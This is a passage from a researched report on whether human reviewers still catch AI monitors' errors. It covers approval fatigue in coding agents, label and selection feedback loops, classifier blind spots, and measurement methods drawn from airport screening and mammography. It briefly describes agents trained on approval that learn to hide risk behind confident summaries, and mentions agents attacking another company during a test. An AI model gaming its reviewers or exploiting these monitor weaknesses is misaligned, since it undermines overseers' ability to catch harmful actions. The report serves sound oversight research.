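So far, *d* has been the same for every action, but experienced reviewers can learn where their monitor is weak. Suppose the company's monitor misses 20 harmful actions a day, all of them encoded commands. Reviewers have learned to decode unflagged encoded commands, but they approve unflagged plain commands without reading them. They catch 16 of the 20 harmful actions, so four go through.

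An update then cuts the monitor's misses to 16, of which 10 are encoded and 6 are plain. Reviewers keep the habits that suited the old monitor's errors, so they catch 8 of the 10 encoded commands and none of the plain ones. Now 8 harmful actions go through instead of 4, although the monitor has improved.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call an update compatible if it fits users' experience of the previous version. They found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. Users may also be slow to adjust to an update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research showing that people often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse.

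In a loop, the harm can outlast the adjustment period. The 6 plain commands enter the training data labeled "harmless", so the next monitor learns to let similar ones through. The update has shifted errors from actions that reviewers check to actions where they defer to the monitor, and correction is slowest there. Frequent updates could keep shifting errors this way, because reviewers would have little time to learn each new monitor's weaknesses.

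Bansal and colleagues proposed a training objective that penalises new errors, and found that it could make updates more compatible while keeping them accurate. But the method depends on knowing which of the old model's answers were right. Suppose the old monitor missed a harmful command and a reviewer approved it. If the company judges the old answers from assisted labels, that miss counts as correct, and the objective would penalise a new monitor for rightly flagging the command.

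## Evidence from the oversight of AI agents and language models

A reviewer's mistaken approval can damage a future monitor only if someone uses it to train or test that monitor. The risk at a company therefore depends on what its reviewers see and what the company does with their decisions. Both are changing quickly for AI agents. Developers used to ask people to approve each risky command, but AI classifiers now make many of those decisions. Developers also use AI to judge other models' answers and to choose which agent transcripts people should investigate.

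### Approval prompts

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to ask users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users saw the proposed command but no monitor's verdict, so a user who approved carelessly was deferring to the agent itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

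The two figures don't show that deference grew, because Anthropic may have counted different users or prompts. Even a 97% approval rate could be right. At the imaginary coding-agent company, where 1% of actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99%.

Anthropic therefore tested how carefully people check. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

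This is direct evidence that people supervising an agent can miss obvious dangers, and it suggests that they check less carefully as a session goes on. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so real users may be more careful.

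Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may be easier to understand than commands, but users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

Many users have stopped reviewing some commands. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking for approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users don't approve or reject these commands individually, so a monitor trained on approvals would learn nothing from them.

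### Classifiers that replace the prompts

In auto mode, a classifier checks risky actions before they run. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. The ordinary permission prompts return only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic gave the classifier the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published counts show how its decisions overlapped with the testers':

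| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, a conditional miss rate of 95%. Using both checks would have reduced the number that got through from 116 to 110. The testers never saw the classifier's verdicts, so deference to it cannot explain this result. They might have been even less careful if they had known that the classifier had allowed a command. An attentive expert could catch many more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

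Unlike the imaginary company's monitor, the classifier does not seem to learn from approvals. At launch, it was Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6 with written rules about what to block. After the safety company Apollo Research tested it with simulated attacks, Anthropic improved it mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Neither post mentions training it on users' approvals.

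People's decisions can still distort tests of the classifier. Anthropic measured its miss rate on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore excluded any action that an employee wrongly approved and nobody flagged afterwards. Suppose agents went beyond what users wanted 100 times and people noticed 60 of those actions. If the classifier missed 10 of the 60 and 30 of the other 40, the test would show a miss rate of 17%, but the true rate would be 40%.

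An approval can also influence the classifier within a session, without retraining. The classifier has to determine whether the user consented to an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly determined that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. A hasty approval can therefore make the classifier more likely to allow a later, more dangerous action.

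OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without approval. A separate agent reviews the other 720 and approves 713. After four of the seven rejections, Codex finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user, who would once have decided on all 720.

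Trębacz and colleagues measured how often the system would get in users' way by running it on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If some of those users had approved something dangerous, a correct rejection would have lowered this score. They tested safety separately on synthetic cases, where careless approvals could not affect the answers. The system caught 90.3% of the cases in which the agent did more than the user wanted. Users' mistakes could still affect the system if OpenAI made it less cautious to raise the first score. OpenAI also tracks how often users override the system, but the researchers do not describe training it on those decisions.

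### Judges that learn from human ratings

Some AI judges are designed to learn from people. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use its scores to train another model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Leike and colleagues to repeat this process, so that increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly powerful systems.

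Raters who compare answers without seeing a score provide blind labels. If they first see an AI judge's opinion, as the reviewers of the video ads did, label feedback can occur.

Developers can also adapt a judge to people by changing when it raises an alarm. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, present automated code review as a response to AI systems that write more code than people can check thoroughly. According to ZenML's *Deploying agentic code review at scale with GPT-5-Codex*, OpenAI favoured precision over catching every bug, because false alarms would make developers lose trust in the tool. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the tool's comments.

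This is a sensible choice, because people ignore a tool that is often wrong. But it also lets more bugs pass without a comment, which could encourage errors of omission like those in breast screening.

### Review of flagged transcripts

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate-severity alerts by the time OpenAI first described how it monitors its own coding agents. Many of these conversations came from staff deliberately testing the system. The alerts went to the company's safety oversight and security response teams, so these reviewers started with conversations the monitor had already selected and rated.

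By October 2026, OpenAI had several automated stages before human review. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If human reviewers read the AI investigator's account of a case, they may defer to its conclusion as well as to the original flag. If OpenAI also used the reviewers' decisions to tune the earlier stages, both label feedback and selection feedback would be possible. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic, which could reveal missed cases as long as the auditors do not use the same stages to choose what to read.

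SecurityBrief also reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This suggests that the monitor catches problems employees notice, but it doesn't show how many problems both miss. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which a model searches users' responses for signs of misbehaviour. The method can find failures that nobody thought to test for, but it has a similar limit, because users won't react to a problem they haven't noticed.

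Even outside investigators may have to rely on AI. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, the research nonprofit METR investigated. Semafor reports that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and collected about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 10,000 novels' worth of text. They used AI to analyse the material because they had too few people and too little time. They worked outside OpenAI's management, but their findings depended partly on an AI system's analysis.

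### When the agent learns to please its reviewers

Training an agent on reviewers' decisions creates a different problem from training a monitor on them. The monitor learns to imitate the decisions, while an agent trained to win approval learns whatever makes approval more likely.

Suppose the coding-agent company's agents can describe the same risky database change in two ways. Reviewers approve 70% of these changes when the description lists what could go wrong, and 95% when it is short and confident. An agent rewarded for approval will learn to write short, confident descriptions, even though the change is just as risky. A monitor would copy the reviewers' mistakes, but rewarding the agent for approval makes those mistakes more common.

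In label feedback only the record is wrong, but here the agents' behaviour also changes. Correcting the stored labels would repair the monitor's training data, but the company would still have to retrain the agents.

The two effects can also reinforce each other. If the monitor and the agents train on the same approvals, the monitor may learn to treat confidently described changes as harmless while the agents learn to describe their changes confidently. Anthropic's classifier is partly protected from this because it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations.

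Mitchell and colleagues argue that ordinary use of AI agents could produce such a loop. Supervising an agent is tiring, so people begin to approve fluent plans quickly. Developers count approvals and completed tasks as success, so training favours confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simple plans that are easy to skim. These make careful supervision even harder. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever people approve actions they have not properly checked.

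The studies they cite support parts of this argument. In one, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Other researchers found that people preferred and trusted models that were more inclined to agree with them. In a study of real conversations with Claude, users gave favourable ratings to exchanges that left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. These findings make it plausible that training on approval would reward the wrong behaviour.

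Mitchell and colleagues infer the loop itself, and call it "potential". They suggest tracking whether an agent's style changes as its users tire, but report no experiment that does this over successive rounds of training. Anthropic's figures only partly support their argument. The testers' performance on dangerous commands supports the claim that people approve without checking, but users reject 39% of plans, so a fluent plan is far from certain to be approved.

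Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a longer plan already under way. They also cite brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, which is a different task from supervising agents. The difference between using a search engine and supervising an agent is a better reason to expect slow adaptation, though it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

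Mitchell and colleagues say that better explanations and logs can help but may not be enough, because a tired reviewer may not read an explanation and a wrong one can anchor the reviewer's judgement. Reviewers with better tools also still need breaks and a reasonable workload.

Mitchell and colleagues question the expectation that better alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has shown that AI systems can be this reliable, and that training on human preferences depends on the same ratings that tired reviewers may get wrong. They add that developers increasingly use feedback from AI models instead, which leaves people less able to correct mistakes. However, AI feedback would also weaken this loop, because tired reviewers' approvals would have less influence on training.

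### Judging a model that knows more than the judge

Better-rested reviewers may not be enough, because a model may know more about a question than they do. Researchers working on *scalable oversight* look for ways to judge models that are more capable than the judge. These judgements could then help train later models.

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which people knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. In the first, 192 people answered questions that were hard without specialist knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly. People estimated how likely each answer was before and after talking to the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage.

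In the second experiment, people could check GPT-4's long answers online, and some also had GPT-4's guidance on how to investigate its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. If the same happens in a review queue, some wrong labels will come from reviewers who spent time checking, so a company can't assume that longer reviews produce independent labels.

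Earlier work by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people who talked to a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Another possibility is that people asked more about the hardest questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway.

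An example shows why the strategy can work at first. Suppose a reviewer faces 100 yes-or-no questions, knows the answers to 20 and would have to guess the other 80. Working alone, they would get about 60 right. A model gets 75 right, including 15 of the 20 that the reviewer knows. If the reviewer answers those 20 and copies the model on the rest, they get 20 + 60 = 80 right, more than either would alone. But they have corrected only five of the model's 25 errors, all on questions they could have answered without it.

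Now suppose a better model gets 95 right, including all 20 that the reviewer knows. The same strategy scores 95, as the model would alone, and corrects none of its five errors. A company that tracked only accuracy would see it rise from 80% to 95% and miss that the human check no longer added anything.

A more capable model may also be more persuasive when it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which an AI adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate. Reviewers therefore still need independent knowledge, even when they can ask the model to defend its answer.

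### Which parts of the loop researchers have observed

Direct evidence from AI oversight is strongest for people's failure to catch errors and weakest for the effects of retraining classifiers. Companies may avoid some of those effects by giving classifiers written rules instead of training them on human approvals.

| Link | Evidence from AI oversight | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| People approve dangerous actions | Anthropic's test of 1,053 people | Not needed for this link |
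| People check less carefully over time | The same test, comparing different people within sessions | A fall in detection at Polish colonoscopy centres, with other possible causes |
| Seeing an AI's answer makes people miss more of its errors | Groups judging unsafe plans, though possibly not assigned at random | Breast-screening experiments |
| AI verdicts influence stored labels | The video-ad comparison, with two reviewers working without the AI's findings | Larger annotation experiments |
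| Retraining on influenced labels increases errors | No direct test | Hospital simulations |
| Training on approval makes agents harder to supervise | Inferred by Mitchell and colleagues from studies of separate steps | No direct test |

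## How to measure whether reviewers still catch the monitor's errors

A company could test the first four of these links on its own reviewers, but the statistics it already collects would not be enough.

### Why the usual figures mislead

Reviewers can agree with the monitor 100% of the time because it is always right or because they have stopped checking. Override counts have the same weakness, as does the monitor's accuracy when measured against labels that reviewers assigned after seeing its verdicts. Reviewers who copy every verdict never override the monitor, and their labels give it a perfect score.

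Asking a second reviewer to confirm the decisions doesn't help if both reviewers saw the monitor's verdict. If two reviewers judge independently and each misses a random 20% of the harmful actions that the monitor missed, they will agree on 68% of those actions. If both defer to the monitor 95% of the time and otherwise judge as before, each will miss 96% of the actions and they will agree on 92%. A manager who treated agreement as a sign of quality would conclude that the reviewers had improved.

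Something similar may have happened with the video ads. The three reviewers who saw the AI findings had an agreement score of 0.61 about the product (1 is perfect), compared with 0.17 for the two who worked without them. Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the same findings may raise agreement, though the two groups were partly different people and the findings may have pointed to real defects.

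### Blind second review

The company needs to know the conditional miss rate, the share of the monitor's misses that the reviewer also misses. The most direct way to estimate it is to have a second person judge a random sample of actions without seeing the monitor's verdict or the first reviewer's decision. When this person finds a harmful action that the monitor didn't flag, the company can check whether the first reviewer caught it.

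A crime laboratory in Houston does something similar with bullets and cartridge cases. A second examiner analyses some of the evidence without access to the first examiner's notes or conclusions, and the two discuss their results only after a manager has reviewed both (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*).

The main difficulty is the amount of reading. If the company estimates a rate *p* from *n* monitor misses, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This is widest when *p* is 50%, so a company that doesn't know the rate in advance should plan for that value. For a margin of 10 percentage points, it needs

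n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 monitor misses

In every 10,000 actions, the coding-agent company's improved monitor from the earlier example misses 10 harmful ones. A random sample would need about 96,000 actions to include 96 misses. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take 800 hours. If the company reviewed 100 actions a day, it would need more than two and a half years, and monthly retraining would have replaced the monitor about 30 times by then.

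Sampling suspicious kinds of action more heavily reduces the work. If 500 of the day's actions are encoded commands and 8 of the 10 misses are among them, the company can find 96 misses in 6,000 encoded commands. But the result applies only to encoded commands, and the company must already know where its monitor is weak.

The second reviewer will also miss some harmful actions, probably the same difficult ones. Suppose the monitor misses 100 harmful actions and the first reviewer misses 60 of those. The second reviewer finds 30 of the 40 that the first one caught, but only 15 of the other 60. The first reviewer missed 15 of the 45 that the second one found, so the company estimates the conditional miss rate at 33% instead of 60%. Second reviewers therefore need more time and better tools than the people they are checking.

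### Seeded cases

A *seeded case* has a known right answer, and the company places it in the review stream to test the reviewer. Using 96 harmful seeded cases that the monitor doesn't flag gives the same margin of error as sampling 96,000 actions. If the company places five a day, the test takes less than three weeks.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that companies whose AI agents do AI research plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measure the share that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Dividing this share by the monitors' miss rate gives the conditional miss rate, which is the share of the monitors' misses that reviewers also miss. If 4% of the flaws get past both and the monitors miss 10%, the conditional miss rate is 40%.

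Outside testers have planted failures to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 people also used a planted case, but it tested how users respond to permission prompts.

Many planted flaws would never reach a reviewer. Anthropic's monitors, for example, flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. If reviewers see only flagged cases, they never see the flaws the monitor missed, so the conditional miss rate is 100% however careful they are. Companies should therefore record the stage at which each flaw was missed.

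The seeded cases also have to be as hard to catch as the monitor's real misses. In the earlier example, reviewers working blind missed 10% of plain harmful commands and 60% of encoded ones. If the company planted them in their usual proportions, 80 to 20, and removed the flags, reviewers would miss 20% of the planted commands. But 8 of the monitor's 10 real misses are encoded, so reviewers would miss 50% of the real misses. A better method is to write about 960 realistic harmful actions, run the monitor on them and plant the 96 or so that it misses.

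### Evidence from airport screening

Many airports use seeded cases every day. In *threat image projection*, software inserts an image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

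About 100 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, which required an average of 214 projections. The coding-agent company could therefore estimate its whole team's miss rate fairly quickly, but not each reviewer's. Giving each of its 12 reviewers 100 seeded cases would take eight months at five cases a day across the team.

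The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did well on projections tended to do well in these tests, so the projections measured a relevant skill. But screeners detected 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for projections. Seeded cases may therefore be better for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many real threats they miss.

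One possible reason is that some projections look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that in about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. They estimated that removing this clue would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The choice of bag mattered more, since detection was about 10 percentage points lower when they excluded images with few objects. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. Similarly, reviewers will find a dangerous command more easily on its own than in the middle of a long, legitimate script.

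Some kinds of error are also easy to leave out of a test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI review systems. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers. A company that plants only dangerous commands won't learn whether its reviewers notice when an agent has skipped a backup.

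### How testing changes reviewers

People may be more careful if they recognise a test. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more errors on disguised test samples than on declared ones. The Houston laboratory's quality staff therefore give their test samples invented suspects, police case numbers and ordinary police packaging. Analysts recognised 51 of the 973 samples submitted from 2015 to 2018 as tests. The coding-agent company could disguise its test cases by copying a real session and changing one command.

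Even well-disguised test cases can change reviewers' behaviour, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in Wolfe and colleagues' original experiment, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. The airport projected threats into 2.9% of images. At that rate, the company would plant 290 harmful actions a day, and reviewers would encounter unflagged harmful actions 30 times as often as they would without the test. They might therefore catch a much larger share of them.

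This could be a narrow benefit. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a rare T or O among similar letters. Extra trials with a known target helped students find that letter in the ordinary trials too. But when all the extra trials contained the same letter, students got no better at finding the other one. Similarly, planting plain commands might make reviewers better at catching plain commands but not encoded ones, and the company's test would show only the improvement. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

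Feedback also needs care. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not consistently change. This reluctance increased more in studies that gave feedback after every trial, perhaps because most of the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no projection. Reporting results in batches might avoid both problems, but Caruso and colleagues had data on batch feedback from only one publication.

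### Showing or hiding the verdict at random

Reviewers may have a high conditional miss rate because they defer to the monitor or because the cases are hard. To separate the two, the company can hide the monitor's verdict on a random half of the seeded cases, much as Cusacovich and colleagues did with their AI assistant's diagnoses. If reviewers miss 80% of cases when they see that the monitor raised no flag and 50% when they see no verdict, seeing the verdict adds 30 percentage points to the miss rate.

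Measuring the difference to within 10 percentage points can take 384 cases, 192 in each group. The company should also hide the verdict on some ordinary actions, so that reviewers can't recognise a test case by its missing verdict. Reviewers may still be unusually careful when they see no verdict, which would exaggerate the verdict's effect. But if months of working with the monitor have changed reviewers' own judgement, as in the face experiment, hiding the verdict won't reverse that change, and the test will underestimate the monitor's influence.

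Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, also recommend testing the same people with and without the automated checker. They include sound cases as well as flawed ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise look perfect. Their score combines both results:

d′ = z(share of flawed cases detected) − z(share of sound cases rejected)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. In their example, people wrongly reject 5% of sound cases. Working alone, they detect 50% of flawed cases (d′ = 1.64), and with a checker they detect 91% (d′ = 2.99). The checker alone has a d′ of 2.5. If people and the checker use separate evidence and people take full account of both, the squares of their d′ values add up to the square of the combined d′: 1.64² + 2.5² ≈ 2.99².

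Suppose people using the checker scored only 2.6. They would detect 83% of flawed cases, barely more than the 80% the checker would detect alone at the same false-alarm rate. The shortfall could arise because people defer to the checker, because they and the checker rely on overlapping evidence, or because a simple flag conveys less information than a detailed score. A test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases would be too small to establish such a gap, because each score has a standard error of about 0.25.

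### Cheaper warning signs

Logs of reviewers' behaviour take almost no effort to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, a declining rate of disagreement, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each may mean that people have stopped checking, though practice or a better monitor could also explain the first two.

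Logs are more informative when they show that a reviewer could not have judged the case. If reviewers decode only 30% of unflagged encoded commands, and choose them roughly at random, they can't recognise the harm in the other 70%. The company can then conclude, without planting test commands, that reviewers miss at least about 70% of harmful commands of this kind, unless they reject some without decoding them.

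These signs become less reliable when people know managers use them to judge performance. A reviewer can open the decoder, wait 30 seconds and approve the command without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. A company might therefore use the logs mainly to decide where to run a proper test.

Errors discovered after review are also useful evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording whether people found each defect in AI-generated work during review or afterwards, and how much AI systems helped with the review. Unlike seeded cases, these errors are certain to be realistic, but this method counts only the errors that someone eventually notices.

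### Comparing one monitor with the next

To decide whether each new monitor is better than the last, the company can keep a fixed set of blind-labelled cases out of training and run every version on it. Assisted labels would favour the version that influenced them. The company should compare misses and false positives at the threshold it uses in practice, since the AUC can stay flat while false positives rise.

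Suppose the set contains 100 harmful actions and the old monitor misses 10. The new one catches six of those 10 but misses two that the old one caught, so it misses six in total. Only the eight actions on which the versions differ show which is better, and a split of six to two could easily be chance.

If the company also stores reviewers' blind decisions on the same actions, it can check whether the monitor and the reviewers still make different mistakes. Suppose the old monitor missed 10 harmful actions and reviewers missed five of those, while the new monitor missed six and reviewers also missed five of those. The monitor has improved, but it and the reviewers still both miss five actions. The correct answers have to come from more thorough experts or from seeded cases, because the reviewers' own labels would mark everything they missed as harmless.

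A fixed set becomes less useful with age. New agents may behave differently from those in the set, and scores can rise because engineers keep choosing versions that do well on these cases. The airport had a similar problem, even though it replaced at least 10% of its threat images every year. Detection rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images.

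The company can detect ageing by regularly labelling a new batch of cases and running both the old and the new monitor on it. Suppose the old monitor misses 25 of 100 harmful actions in the new batch, compared with 10 in the old batch, and the new monitor misses 22, compared with 6. The agents' behaviour has then probably changed in ways that neither monitor handles well. Gan and Gan recommend such retests to catch a checker that has failed without anyone noticing. Ideally, people who have not worked with the monitor would label the new batch.

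## Keeping reviewers' judgements independent of the monitor

If tests show that reviewers catch fewer harmful actions when they see the monitor's verdict, the company could reveal the verdict only after reviewers make a first judgement, or hide it completely and let someone else settle disagreements between the reviewer and the monitor. Breast-screening researchers have tried several such designs with AI, some on tens or hundreds of thousands of women.

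### Double reading and arbitration

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains that two radiologists read every mammogram in most organised screening programmes in Europe. If they disagree, a consensus meeting or arbitration panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some centres also discuss cases where both readers want a recall. The second reading catches cancers that one person would miss, and arbitration removes many false alarms.

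Even two human readers don't always work independently. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a Google study of five British screening services, which had different rules on whether the second reader could see the first reader's opinion.

### Seeing the verdict first

The design that takes the least work shows the reviewer the monitor's verdict from the start. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this design on mammograms from 220 women, including 95 cancers. Either an AI system or a radiologist marked suspicious areas, and one of four other radiologists then reviewed the marks and made the final decision.

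The second readers did not simply defer to the AI system. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI system as when it was a radiologist. Second readers also corrected an error more often when they knew that the first reader was an AI system (19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they did not know).

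Most of this extra scrutiny went to false alarms, however. Across both kinds of first reader, the first reader missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader missed it too in 32 of them (62%). When the first reader had marked the cancer, the second reader dismissed it in only 13 of 316 readings. Some of the missed cancers were probably hard for anyone to see, so the first reader's influence explains only part of the gap. The sample was also small, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI system. Still, the results suggest that this design works better against false alarms than against misses, which are the greater danger for the coding-agent company.

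### Judging first and revising later

Another approach is to make people think about a case for themselves before they can rely on the advice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on interfaces of this kind. The interfaces partly countered the influence of the AI system's answer, but people were less willing to accept the system. This is a practical problem because a reviewer who resents the extra step can enter a quick guess just to reveal the verdict.

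The German PRAIM study tested a milder version in everyday screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data on 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists could choose to read a mammogram in software made by Vara, where some of the researchers work. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI system rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

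Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment in 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, although the other radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway. The design let radiologists correct many misses without alerting them before they had made their own assessment.

But it did not protect against the AI system's misses in the same way. The system tagged 59% of examinations in the AI group as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag before they read the images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The equivalent at the coding-agent company would be to hide the monitor's flags until the reviewer had decided, but show from the start which actions the monitor had labelled harmless.

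Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 of these tagged examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where neither radiologist reported with the AI software, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the system also classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. Deference could explain the difference, but so could chance or radiologists' choice of which examinations to read with AI. Radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these examinations to a consensus meeting, so those using AI were still checking them.

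An AI can still influence reviewers if they are allowed to revise their first judgement, as happened in Pesapane and colleagues' experiment. A company that uses this design should therefore store the first judgement separately, because the revised one was made with the AI's help.

### Reading blind and in parallel

The strongest separation hides the verdict for the whole of the first stage. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' results. If any of the three found something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case with all the information in front of them. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, could then calculate what each combination of readers would have found:

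| Readers | Women sent to consensus | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI system found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did, with slightly fewer recalls. Replacing the second radiologist would save 100,000 readings for every 100,000 women and add about 1,560 consensus discussions. Even if each discussion took five times as long as a reading, the programme would still save a lot of time.

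Adding AI without removing a radiologist creates more work. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI system to two radiologists in screening 15,356 women in Germany. The two radiologists alone would have found 105 cancers, and the AI system added 10. But the number of women discussed at consensus rose from 1,403 to 2,264, which is 86 more for each extra cancer, and recalls rose from 689 to 838.

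### How arbitrators treat AI-only flags

In parallel review, people can still influence each other at arbitration, where they see everyone's opinion. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, clinicians recalled women much less often when only the AI system had flagged them than when only one radiologist had. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two radiologists had found nothing made clinicians at the arbitration meeting less inclined to recall a woman. The blind readings gave these clinicians independent evidence, but they may have given too little weight to the AI system's reading.

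We cannot tell from a recall rate whether the dismissals were mistakes, because women who were not recalled had no further tests. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) could check this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* because they used old mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. They compared the original two readers with the first reader plus Google's AI system, using mammograms from 45,602 women at two British centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it.

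The follow-up records included 371 cancers that the original screening had not found but that appeared before or at the next round. At least one of the two human readers had flagged 51 of these women, and arbitrators upheld 21 of the flags (41%). With AI as the second reader, 124 were flagged before arbitration, but arbitrators upheld only 31 (25%). The AI system therefore more than doubled the number of women flagged before arbitration, but added only 10 to the number still flagged afterwards.

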